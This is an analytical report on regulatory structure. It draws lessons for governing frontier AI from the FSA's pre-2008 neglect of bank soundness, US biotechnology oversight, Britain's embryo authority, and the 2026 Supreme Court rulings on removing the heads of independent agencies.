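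The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) shows how rarely the soundness of banks came up in the regulator's board discussions and senior management reports. Between January 2006 and July 2007, it was the concern of one of the 61 major topics the board discussed, one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports, and five of the 229 items reported by the director responsible for the big banks. Two of those five were about the rival bids for ABN AMRO, but they dealt with which country's regulator would take the lead, not whether the purchase was safe.

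The board spent most of its time on conduct. The FSA was still dealing with mis-sold pensions and mortgages, and in 2003 it had launched Treating Customers Fairly. Firms had to document how they treated customers at every stage, from product design to complaints, and supervisors had to read the documents and visit the firms. The final deadlines were in March and December 2008. The same team, and sometimes the same person, checked both a bank's sales practices and its capital.

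That team was tiny for a bank that had 226,400 employees in more than fifty countries by the end of 2007. The FSA assigned seven people to RBS in early 2005. In 2006 managers adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff", and in February 2007 they merged the RBS team with the one for Barclays. By October 2007, the month of the takeover, the merged team had four and a half people working on RBS. One person covered investment banking at both banks. That person left in September 2007, and the FSA didn't find a replacement until the end of April 2008.

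Supervisors held 50 "close and continuous" meetings with RBS in 2005 and 2006, compared with one with Northern Rock and an average of 100 for the largest retail banks. In 2005 they identified RBS's property lending as a key risk and considered limiting its commercial lending, but decided this was a matter for the bank's own board. By 2007 they trusted RBS enough to reward it with a "regulatory dividend", the FSA's term for lighter supervision of well-run firms, and cut the list of problems it had to fix from 42 to 16.

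### Other reasons for the neglect

Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, concluded in *The Turner Review* (2009) that the agency had focused too much on conduct in its oversight of banks. He warned that conduct work may crowd out prudential work when the economy is doing well and a crisis seems unlikely. This is the problem Biber described, since a regulator can count the customers it has compensated but not the bank failures it has prevented.

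Turner also noted, as an exception, that the FSA greatly tightened its prudential rules for insurers between 2002 and 2004. Equitable Life, a large insurer, had closed to new customers in 2000 because it could not pay the pensions it had guaranteed. So the FSA could take solvency seriously while it held both jobs, at least in an industry that had recently had a failure, but no comparable shock had drawn attention to the big banks.

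The FSA's prudential specialists spent much of their time in 2006 and 2007 on Basel II, a new international agreement on bank capital, which required them to check the models that banks used to estimate their own risks. A bank of RBS's size might have more than a hundred such models. The FSA later judged that this work had not made RBS significantly safer, because the agreement let banks hold far too little capital. An agency with no conduct duties would have had to do the same work.

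Politicians wanted light regulation too. In May 2005 Brown promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch", and the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that the FSA was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure Blair that only six people supervised HSBC, another of the world's largest banks. The board saw the letter and did not object. If the FSA had proposed higher capital requirements before 2007, the banks would almost certainly have complained that it was damaging London as a financial centre. Parliament's Treasury Committee found that the agency lacked the confidence to press unpopular decisions against the industry or politicians (*'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee*, 2009).

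The FSA's leaders also shared the common belief that modern finance had made banks safer. Board members later said they had understood that bank soundness mattered but had not thought it was in danger. The Treasury and the Bank of England were no more alert, even though they did not have to police pension sales. In 2004 they and the FSA identified gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank, but they did not treat the work as a priority, according to the National Audit Office's report *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*.

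### The division of 2013

In 2009 the FSA's board considered keeping the agency whole and creating a sub-board for each job. It put off the decision until after the general election, and in June 2010 the new coalition government decided to break up the FSA. Since 1 April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, has supervised the soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of all financial firms. It also supervises the solvency of the thousands of smaller firms that the PRA does not cover, so it does both jobs, as the FSA did.

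A bank therefore has two supervisors, which ask it for different information and may want it to do different things. The law requires them to coordinate and publish a memorandum on how they will do it. The head of each sits on the other's governing body. A new bank applies to the PRA, which cannot license it without the FCA's consent.

The PRA can direct the FCA not to act if it believes that the action could threaten financial stability, or bring down a bank in a way that would harm the wider system. The FCA has no such power over the PRA. If the FCA wanted a weak bank to pay £3 billion at once to customers it had cheated, for example, the PRA could block the demand on either of these grounds. Compensation can be large enough for this power to matter. By 2019 British banks and other firms had paid about £38 billion to customers to whom they had mis-sold payment protection insurance, which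 was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job.

The PRA normally has to publish such a direction, so the public can see that a regulator has put stability ahead of fairness. A manager inside the FSA could have made the same choice without telling anyone. But a notice that a bank cannot afford to compensate its customers might start a run, so the law lets the PRA keep a direction secret when publishing it would be against the public interest.

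### Whether division was the cure

The best argument for the split is a case in which the FSA made the opposite mistake. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate that banks calculated from their own estimates of what it cost them to borrow. During the crisis, some banks understated these costs to look healthier. The FSA's auditors later searched its files from January 2007 to May 2009 and found 97,000 documents that mentioned LIBOR or similar rates. Of these, 74 were relevant to such false reporting and 26 referred to it directly, including records of two telephone calls from Barclays. In its management's response to the audit, the FSA (2013) accepted that it had handled the warnings too narrowly. It also said that a regulator with both jobs had been right to put the survival of banks first.

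A separate conduct regulator would have had staff who were not trying to save banks in 2008. It might still have missed 26 messages among 97,000, particularly since setting LIBOR was not then a regulated activity. But the case suggests that the FSA had no permanent bias towards conduct. Its leaders concentrated on whichever danger was more pressing and did the other job less well.

Much of the improvement in bank supervision came before the split. By June 2011, while the FSA was still one agency, its team supervising RBS had grown to 23 people. Tougher rules probably mattered more than staffing or structure. Under Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis, a bank like RBS needs core capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or it faces limits on the dividends it can pay. The FSA estimated that RBS had about 2% by the same definition at the end of 2007, and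 that the new standard would have made the ABN AMRO bid impossible.

Turner answered that a purely prudential agency would keep its attention on banks "even when most of the world assumes" that they are safe. Any regulator is vigilant just after a crisis, so the years since 2013 have not fully tested his claim. The PRA's staff cannot drift into conduct work, but they can still share other people's mistaken belief that the system is sound, and politicians can still press them to go easy on banks.

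Turner found no clear link between how a country organized its financial regulators and how well its banks came through the 2008 crisis. Spain's central bank supervised its banks, while Canada had one prudential regulator for banks and insurers, separate from the central bank. Both countries' banks had fared relatively well by early 2009, though many Spanish savings banks later needed rescue. Singapore and Norway each had a single regulator for both prudential supervision and conduct, and no large domestic bank failed in either country in 2008. Ireland and Iceland also had single regulators, but their banking systems collapsed. The Netherlands had split prudential and conduct regulation between two agencies in 2002, and in October 2008 its government had to buy the Dutch part of ABN AMRO and rescue ING, the country's largest bank. More staff did not guarantee success either. The main US bank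 supervisor kept more than thirty people on site at a bank the size of Citibank, which still needed a bailout.

Australia, the first country to divide its regulators this way, lost no major bank in 2008. But its prudential regulator had missed many warning signs before HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, collapsed in 2001. The official inquiry did not blame the regulator for the collapse. In 2018 and 2019 another inquiry, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, exposed widespread mistreatment of customers, including fees charged to people who had died. Hayne found that the conduct regulator had preferred to negotiate with banks and rarely took them to court, so having a single purpose had not stopped it from being timid. He nevertheless recommended keeping the two agencies separate.

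The FCA has had a similar failure. London Capital & Finance, a firm it regulated, took about £237 million from some 11,600 investors before collapsing in 2019, and an independent investigation found that the FCA had not supervised it effectively. Andrew Bailey, who had led the FCA for most of that period, told Parliament about the "broken machine" he had inherited and the need to set priorities rigorously, as Financial Institutions News reported. The FCA oversees tens of thousands of firms, so it still has to choose between dealing with many small problems and a few large ones. An article in the Bank of Canada's *Financial System Review* argues that regulators' skill, clear roles and information sharing may matter more than structure. Splitting a regulator in two helps make roles clear but makes it harder to share information.

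### The opposite neglect in the United States

American bank supervisors made the opposite mistake before 2008. Several federal agencies had to both keep banks sound and enforce consumer law, and they gave much more weight to soundness. In 1994 Congress told the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to ban unfair practices in mortgage lending. The Federal Reserve made little use of this power until July 2008, after millions of Americans had taken out loans they could not repay.

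High fees and interest rates make a bank more profitable in the short run, so a supervisor concerned with solvency had little reason to object to them. Some supervisors also depended on fees from the banks they oversaw, and a bank could switch to a different supervisor, as Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, did in 2007. Even solvency suffered in this case, because the unaffordable loans helped bring down the lenders.

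Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 by creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau took over most consumer-protection powers from seven agencies and became responsible for checking how banks with more than $10 billion in assets treat their customers. The existing supervisors remained responsible for soundness. Britain created a separate body mainly to keep conduct work from interfering with bank supervision, while the United States did so to protect consumers from the priorities of bank supervisors.

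Congress also allowed concerns about financial stability to override the bureau's rules, but made this harder to do than in Britain. A council of financial regulators can cancel one of the bureau's rules if two-thirds of its members agree that the rule endangers the banking or financial system. In 2017 the acting head of one bank supervisor considered asking the council to block a rule that would have let customers join together to sue banks. He decided not to, and Congress repealed the rule a few months later.

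## Biotechnology: shared among existing agencies in the United States, a new authority in Britain

In the early 1980s, two kinds of biotechnology were developing faster than the law. American companies wanted to sell genetically engineered microbes, plants and medicines. British doctors were creating human embryos outside the body for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had produced its first baby in 1978. The US government divided oversight of genetic engineering among existing agencies, while Britain set up a new authority for embryos. A simple comparison of results would mislead because engineered crops and human embryos raise such different questions, but both systems later dealt with one technique, mitochondrial donation.

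### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

In spring 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group to decide whether the laws that covered traditional breeding and fermentation could also cover genetic engineering. The group concluded that they mostly could. Under the resulting policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), agencies regulate a product by its use, whatever method produced it, so insulin from an engineered bacterium is regulated as a drug, like any other insulin.

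The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took responsibility for most food, human drugs, medical devices and animal drugs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took microbes used as pesticides and most other engineered microbes. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service took plants, animal vaccines and anything that might be a plant pest. If several agencies had jurisdiction over a product, one would lead and the others would coordinate their reviews with it. For instance, the EPA reviews an engineered microbe that kills insects, and the inspection service joins the review if the microbe might harm crops or livestock.

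The working group chose not to seek a new law, reasoning that existing laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner, and that no single law seemed to fit the many uses of engineered products. It also wanted to avoid holding back an "infant industry". These were good reasons to start with existing law but weaker reasons to rely on it permanently, and the group expected that agencies or Congress might have to change the arrangements. Congress has still not passed a general law on biotechnology.

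A committee of senior officials was supposed to keep the agencies' definitions consistent and their reviews equally rigorous. Hoffmann (1989) reports that the administration first proposed a board with powers to supervise and review, but settled for a weaker committee that only coordinated. So when two agencies disagreed, nobody below the president could decide which should give way.

The agencies also never fully followed the rule about uses. From the start, the EPA gave extra scrutiny to microbes that combined genes from different genera (groups of related species), and the agriculture agency required permits for engineered organisms containing genetic material from a plant pest. Both criteria depend on how a scientist made the organism. Fogleman (1987) also objected in *Regulating Science* that Congress had designed these laws for finished products, not scientific research.

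### A salmon reviewed as a drug

The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from a Chinook salmon and DNA from another fish, the ocean pout, that keeps the gene active all year. It reaches market size in 16 to 18 months instead of about three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Salmon*. No US law dealt specifically with engineered animals, so the FDA reviewed the inserted DNA as a veterinary drug. It reasoned that the DNA fit the legal definition of a drug, which includes any article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body.

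The company, AquaBounty, first approached the FDA in 1993 and applied in 1995. The FDA did not publish guidance on how it would handle engineered animals until January 2009, the year AquaBounty submitted its last required study. An advisory committee met in September 2010. The FDA released a draft environmental assessment in December 2012 and approved the salmon on 19 November 2015.

Drug law gave the FDA strong powers, because nobody may sell a new animal drug until the agency has found it safe and effective. The law was less suited to critics' main worry about the salmon, which was that escaped fish would compete or breed with wild salmon. Critics wanted more experts in fisheries and ecology on the advisory committee, which was designed for veterinary medicine. The FDA also has to keep drug applications confidential, which limited public comment. To address the fear of escapes, AquaBounty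 agreed to breed only sterile females, produce the eggs in Canada and ship them to Panama, where the fish would grow in highland tanks. Those tanks could produce about 100 tons a year, compared with a US salmon supply of 700,000 tons.

After the approval, Congress blocked imports of the salmon until the FDA dealt with labelling, and the agency lifted its import alert only in 2019, according to FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon* page. Fishing and environmental groups had sued in 2016, arguing among other things that a fish is not a drug. In *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the FDA on that point in December 2019. A later ruling in the same case, *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Burwell*, acknowledged that the idea "might initially sound strange" but explained that the legal definition of a drug is much broader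 than the everyday one.

The groups had more success with their environmental claims. In November 2020 the judge found that the FDA had not adequately explained why farming the salmon would have insignificant environmental effects (ELR, *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2020)). He left the approval in force while the agency redid its analysis, because revoking it would presumably have meant destroying the fish (Food & Beverage Insider, *FDA ordered to reassess environmental impacts of genetically engineered salmon*). AquaBounty announced in December 2024 that it was closing its last fish farm.

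The FDA led the salmon's review throughout, so overlap between agencies does not explain why it took twenty years. AquaBounty needed fourteen of those years to finish its studies, though it might have gone faster if the FDA had explained earlier what it wanted. The salmon is better evidence of a different problem with old laws. An agency can stretch an old law to cover a new product, but it must then use procedures and advisers that Congress and the agency chose for other purposes.

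### What the biotechnology commission found

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to advise it on keeping the country's lead in the field. In April 2025 the commission reported that more than 15 federal offices had a role in regulating biotechnology and that none could settle disputes over jurisdiction (NSCEB's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies*). Small teams did much of the work. Experts told the commission that the FDA had nine people working on the food safety of engineered plants and microbes, and that the EPA had six reviewing commercial uses of certain microbes. The agriculture agency received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year from 1992 to 2022, and 43 in 2023.

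The commission's worst example was a mosquito engineered to have only non-biting male offspring. Its developers applied to the Agriculture Department in 2010, which handed the case to the FDA in 2011. The FDA spent five years on an environmental assessment, and the case then moved to the EPA, which oversaw field trials from 2021. After 15 years the mosquito still had no US approval, according to the NSCEB staff paper *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026).

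The staff's own figures suggest that the transfers they blame caused only part of the delay. Brazil took nine years to approve the same kind of insect, so some of the delay may come from the difficulty of judging it. The framework has also worked quickly. In the 1990s, all three agencies took two years to review a papaya that resists a virus then ruining Hawaiian farms. Developers told the commission that they overwhelmingly support regulating products by use. They want to know which agency to go to and want the agencies to stop asking for the same data.

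The commission recommended a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House rather than a single biotechnology regulator. The office would map a route to market for each type of product, while the existing agencies kept their legal powers. OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, would settle disagreements between agencies. No one has had that role since 1986, but filling it this way would make the agencies less independent, since the president's staff would choose which agency judged a product. The commission also wanted agencies to exempt familiar products. Its purpose was to compete with China, and it discussed delay much more than the harm that a lighter review might miss.

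Congress has acted on many of NSCEB's smaller ideas. By 1 August 2026, NSCEB counted 26 provisions in law that wholly or partly reflected its recommendations, up from 21 at the start of the year (NSCEB, *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology*, 2026). The coordination office was still only a bill, which its supporters had submitted as an amendment to the annual defence act (NSCEB, *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*). In November the industry's main association also asked for a White House biotechnology office (Bergeson, *BIO Releases Plan to Strengthen U.S. Biotechnology Leadership*, 2026).

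The latest version of the framework dates from 2017. The agencies planned an update for December 2024 but never released it, and Bergeson and Hutton think one is unlikely soon unless Congress acts (*NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products*, 2026). An office might not be enough either. Former officials who discussed the commission's ideas in January 2026 thought progress would depend on leadership and disciplined execution across the agencies (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, *Creating Clear Regulatory Pathways for Biotechnology*, 2026). The commission will not be able to press for these changes after 31 December 2026, when its authority expires (NSCEB).

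### The Warnock report and Britain's embryo authority

In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law on IVF and embryo research should be. Its report of July 1984 recommended a new licensing authority with a lay chair and strong lay representation, because the committee thought the public should not leave such questions to doctors and scientists. The report also recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, though three of the committee's sixteen members opposed any embryo research.

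Parliament took six years to act. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists started a voluntary licensing body that inspected clinics and gave Parliament a working model to examine. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began licensing in August 1991.

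It is a crime in Britain to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the authority, which grants licences for treatment, storage and research. The authority inspects clinics, writes a code of practice and can suspend or revoke a licence. Clinics' fees pay for most of its work. The health secretary appoints the members. Neither the chair nor the deputy may be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. These rules give the authority expert members and make it hard for the professions to capture it by filling its seats.

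Parliament set some limits itself. Nobody may keep an embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and until about then an embryo can still split into twins. Warnock also wanted a fixed number of days because anyone can count them, even if people disagree about when a life begins to matter. The authority cannot waive the limit, and a researcher who breaks it risks ten years in prison.

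Within those limits, the authority has wide discretion. The law lists the purposes for which it may license research, and the authority judges whether each project needs to use embryos. In February 2016, it allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos that would never be implanted. Parliament had written no rule on gene editing, but the authority could approve the work under existing law.

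A dedicated law can still go out of date. The 1990 Act described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that it therefore did not cover cloned embryos, which scientists make without fertilising an egg. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. Higher courts later overturned the ruling and held that the Act did cover cloned embryos. An American court later read an existing law in a similar way when it accepted that a salmon's DNA could be a drug.

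### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child has a tiny share of DNA from the donor, which a daughter can pass on. British law banned implanting an embryo with altered DNA, but a 2008 amendment let Parliament make an exception for mitochondrial disease.

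In early 2011 the health secretary asked the authority to have experts examine whether the technique was safe and effective. They found no evidence that it was unsafe but wanted more experiments, and they reviewed it again in 2013 and 2014. The authority ran a public consultation in 2012 and reported broad support. In February 2015 the Commons approved regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. After a fourth scientific review, the authority decided in December 2016 to allow cautious use, and in March 2017 it gave the first licence to a clinic in Newcastle. The authority still has to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children.

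Britain took six years to get from review to licence, which is not fast, but in that time scientists had answered the scientific questions, Parliament had voted on the moral one, and the authority had applied the result one clinic at a time. In the United States, the FDA regulates the same technique and treats altered embryos as a kind of biological product. Since December 2015, Congress has used a spending clause in the annual budget law to stop the agency from considering applications that involve heritable changes to an embryo. Congress imposed this restriction without the years of review and consultation that came before the British vote. One American doctor went to Mexico to use the technique.

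### The attempt to abolish the authority

The new coalition government proposed abolishing the authority in July 2010, a few months before asking for the mitochondrial review. It wanted fewer public bodies and lower costs. Most of the authority's work would go to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, and its research licensing would go to a new health research regulator. The Public Bodies Act of 2011 let ministers make the transfer by order. An earlier government had tried to merge the authority with the human tissue regulator, but dropped the plan in 2007 after a parliamentary committee opposed it.

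The Care Quality Commission was poorly prepared to take on new duties. It had been formed by a merger in 2009, and in 2011 it admitted that it had failed to act on a nurse's warnings of abuse at Winterbourne View, a hospital for people with learning disabilities. In March 2012 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee advised against giving it the embryo authority's work at that time. Embryos would have been a very small part of its job, and small duties can shrink inside a large organisation, as FEMA's had.

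When the government consulted the public in 2012, most respondents opposed the transfer. They feared that expertise would scatter and that clinics doing both treatment and research would face two regulators instead of one. In January 2013 ministers dropped the plan and asked Justin McCracken, a former head of the Health Protection Agency, to look for savings and reconsider a merger with the tissue regulator. He advised keeping the two bodies separate but having them share more services, and the government agreed.

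The authority survived partly by luck, because a stronger Care Quality Commission would have been harder to reject as a replacement. Although clinics and researchers paid the authority's fees and put up with its inspections, they also preferred it to a general inspectorate, because its licence helped reassure the public about work that many people found disturbing. Their support could be a sign of capture, but patients' groups and many members of the House of Lords also backed the authority.

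### Existing agencies or a dedicated body

Sector agencies already know how people use a product and have the power to inspect, fine or ban. An FDA reviewer who has spent years on insulin can apply the same knowledge of diabetes when bacteria make the hormone. Britain's government applied this reasoning to AI in a March 2023 white paper, which left the technology to existing regulators and warned that a new one would cause confusion and conflict with them. In April 2023 the heads of four US enforcement agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said that their existing powers applied to automated systems. In May 2023 Christina Montgomery of IBM told a Senate hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself.

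But dividing the work among existing agencies has left the gaps and overlaps that the biotechnology commission described. No American agency has the job of understanding genetic engineering as a whole, so each new kind of organism starts an argument about which agency should regulate it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar objection to the white paper in July 2023, noting that no regulator had full responsibility for areas such as recruitment. At the Senate hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) presents the Warnock committee as a model for AI because it found a limit that a divided public could accept and that gave scientists room to work.

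Parliament could define the British authority's remit exactly because an embryo outside the body is easy to recognise and only a limited number of clinics and laboratories handle them. Most technologies lack such a clear boundary, including genetic engineering in 1986 and AI as a whole today. Frontier models are closer to the embryo case. A few companies develop them, and a law can define them by computing power or capability, though that definition will become outdated sooner than the 14-day limit on embryo research. A dedicated body could examine these models before release while sector agencies continued to police their uses, but they would need a rule for whose decision prevails when they disagree, which the 1986 framework lacked.

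## Trump v. Slaughter: how independent a US regulator can now be

Anyone designing a US regulator for frontier AI now has to assume that the president can dismiss its leaders at any time and for any reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from such dismissal. The same day, it upheld this kind of protection for the Federal Reserve, but an AI regulator probably could not use that exception. Congress still has other ways to make an agency independent, though several of them work less well when the president can dismiss its leaders.

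### What Humphrey's Executor allowed

William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. President Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and dismissed him in 1933, two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty, and Roosevelt gave none. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his lost pay.

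Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because officials who carry out the law act for the president. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC did not use executive power. They called its work "quasi-legislative" because it helped Congress by investigating and filling in the details of a law, and "quasi-judicial" because it helped the courts by judging cases.

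Congress could therefore put a regulator under commissioners whom the president appointed but could not fire over policy disagreements. Within weeks, the House added such protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, and dozens of other agencies later received it. But the reasoning was weak from the start, because the FTC was already bringing cases against companies. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2020 it refused to extend the 1935 rule to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has a single director.

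### The ruling of June 2026

The Supreme Court considered the FTC's dismissal clause again in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district judge followed the 1935 decision and ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order, and six of the nine justices eventually ruled for the president.

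Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a president. He reasoned that one person cannot carry out every law, so other officials do it on the president's behalf, and voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can dismiss them. Roberts found that the FTC uses executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in the name of the United States. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will.

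Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention any presidential power to dismiss officials. Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. She thought the Court should leave such choices to elected politicians. The 1789 laws that set up the first government departments assumed that the president could dismiss their heads. Roberts took this as proof of a power that Congress cannot limit, but Sotomayor argued that the House had debated only whether the president had the power, not whether Congress could restrict it.

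Roberts also doubted that independence takes politics out of regulation, arguing that an agency shielded from the president often becomes more obedient to Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission fits that description, since its overseers in Congress pressed it to get reactors built faster. But Congress can still use budgets and hearings to influence an agency when the president can dismiss its commissioners, so the ruling adds pressure from the president without removing pressure from Congress.

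Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that a president can now use the sweeping powers of independent agencies together. Congress had given the agencies those powers perhaps only because it believed that presidents would not control them. Gorsuch imagined a business that survives an investigation by one agency, only for another to outlaw one of its long-standing practices. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto that, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. An AI regulator that could block a company's main product would give the president one more such power.

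### Which agencies the ruling reaches

The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. Sotomayor's list of affected agencies includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. An AI regulator that issued rules, licensed models or fined developers would have the kinds of power Roberts called executive.

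Roberts left open whether Congress may still protect judges on specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, or officials below the top of an agency from removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor who has written on agency design, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that the Court had made no exception for the civil service.

Congress may still be able to protect a body that only investigates. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and cited an earlier case that treated gathering information as assisting Congress. An AI agency that tested models and reported the results to Congress might qualify if it gave developers no orders. The National Transportation Safety Board has a similar role in aviation.

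This design is legally uncertain for two reasons. Sotomayor counted the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies the ruling may affect. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A testing body that relied on developers to volunteer their models would be legally safer than one that could force them to hand models over, but developers could withhold their most worrying models.

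### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The Federal Reserve sets US interest rates, and the president may dismiss its seven governors only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was dismissing one of them, Lisa Cook, after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued.

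Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, held that the president had to explain the evidence against Cook and give her a chance to reply before dismissing her. Courts may also decide whether the cause is serious enough, and may keep a governor in office in the meantime. Roberts did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or would justify dismissal.

The government had not argued that the governors' protection from removal was unconstitutional, but Roberts upheld it to avoid leaving the central bank's status in doubt. He relied on the history of the national banks that Congress created in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose 20 of the second bank's 25 directors, and the president could not dismiss those 20. The founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency, and Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as continuing their solution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious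 tension" between this reasoning and the FTC ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

Congress could try to use this exception by making the Federal Reserve the AI regulator. Roberts seems to have anticipated this, writing in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Licensing a chatbot or testing whether a model can help make a weapon would be such a power. Even the bank's present powers are not entirely secure. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that important questions remain about how much executive power the bank may use while its governors are protected from removal.

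If Congress instead copied the Federal Reserve's structure in a new AI body, with long terms, private shareholders and its own income, courts might still not protect the body's members from removal by the president, because that structure was not the main reason the Court made an exception for the Fed. The Congressional Research Service expects that courts may look for a precedent from the country's first decades before they allow such protection elsewhere. There is no obvious precedent from that period for an independent body that judged whether a technology was safe. Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should justify an exception only in matters of money. A future Court might extend the exception on that basis, but drafters cannot count on it.

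### The nuclear regulator under presidential control

President Trump began directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) more than a year before the Court confirmed that he could dismiss officials like its commissioners. His February 2025 order sent even the NRC's routine rules through White House regulatory review. In May 2025 he ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reduce its staff, though it could add licensing staff.

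In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), without giving a cause. Hanson's term ran until 2029. Energy Department officials also took seats on a steering committee at the NRC. This gave the department, which develops reactors, a formal role inside a regulator that Congress had separated from the promotion of nuclear power in 1974. More than a tenth of the NRC's staff left.

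The administration argues that voters chose a president who promised more energy, and that an unelected commission should not stand in the way. After Hanson's dismissal, a White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders work towards the same goals. In the May order, the administration blamed the NRC for slow and costly licensing, and for trying to guard against tiny risks without weighing the downsides of going without nuclear power. Many of the NRC's critics had said the same for years, and Congress had already used the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to tell the agency to be more efficient.

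Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, warned that a regulator under political and industry influence makes an accident more likely. Gregory Jaczko, her predecessor, thought the May order would badly damage the country's nuclear safety system. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the industry would fail if the government did not put safety first. Their argument is about how officials behave as well as who gives the orders, because commissioners who saw a colleague lose his job without explanation may hesitate to vote against a reactor that the president wants.

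Some evidence suggests that licensing has become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took 18 months instead of the planned 27. The reactor uses liquid sodium as a coolant, as Fermi 1 did. The commissioners approved its construction permit in March 2026, but TerraPower still needs an operating licence. The quick review doesn't show whether the NRC missed anything, and the ADVANCE Act may deserve part of the credit for the speed.

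The NRC's rule for fusion machines, by contrast, was delayed. These machines would release energy by joining atoms and cannot melt down, so the NRC planned to regulate them more lightly than ordinary reactors. Fusion companies wanted the rule, but an extra stage of review takes time even when the president supports the industry. Since the June ruling, commissioners dismissed like Hanson have had very little chance of winning their jobs back in court.

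### Appointments and voting rules

The Senate must still confirm an agency's leaders, but it cannot stop the president from dismissing them soon afterward. Confirmation gives senators more influence over a commission than over an agency with a single head, because the president can usually appoint an acting head when the position is vacant, but the general law on vacancies does not let the president fill empty seats on an independent commission with acting members.

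Without removal protection, fixed terms lose most of their value. In *Cook*, Roberts described such a term as a ceiling on an official's time in office, not a floor. Party-balance rules are weaker too, because a president can dismiss every commissioner from the other party. When the Court ruled in *Slaughter*, the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans.

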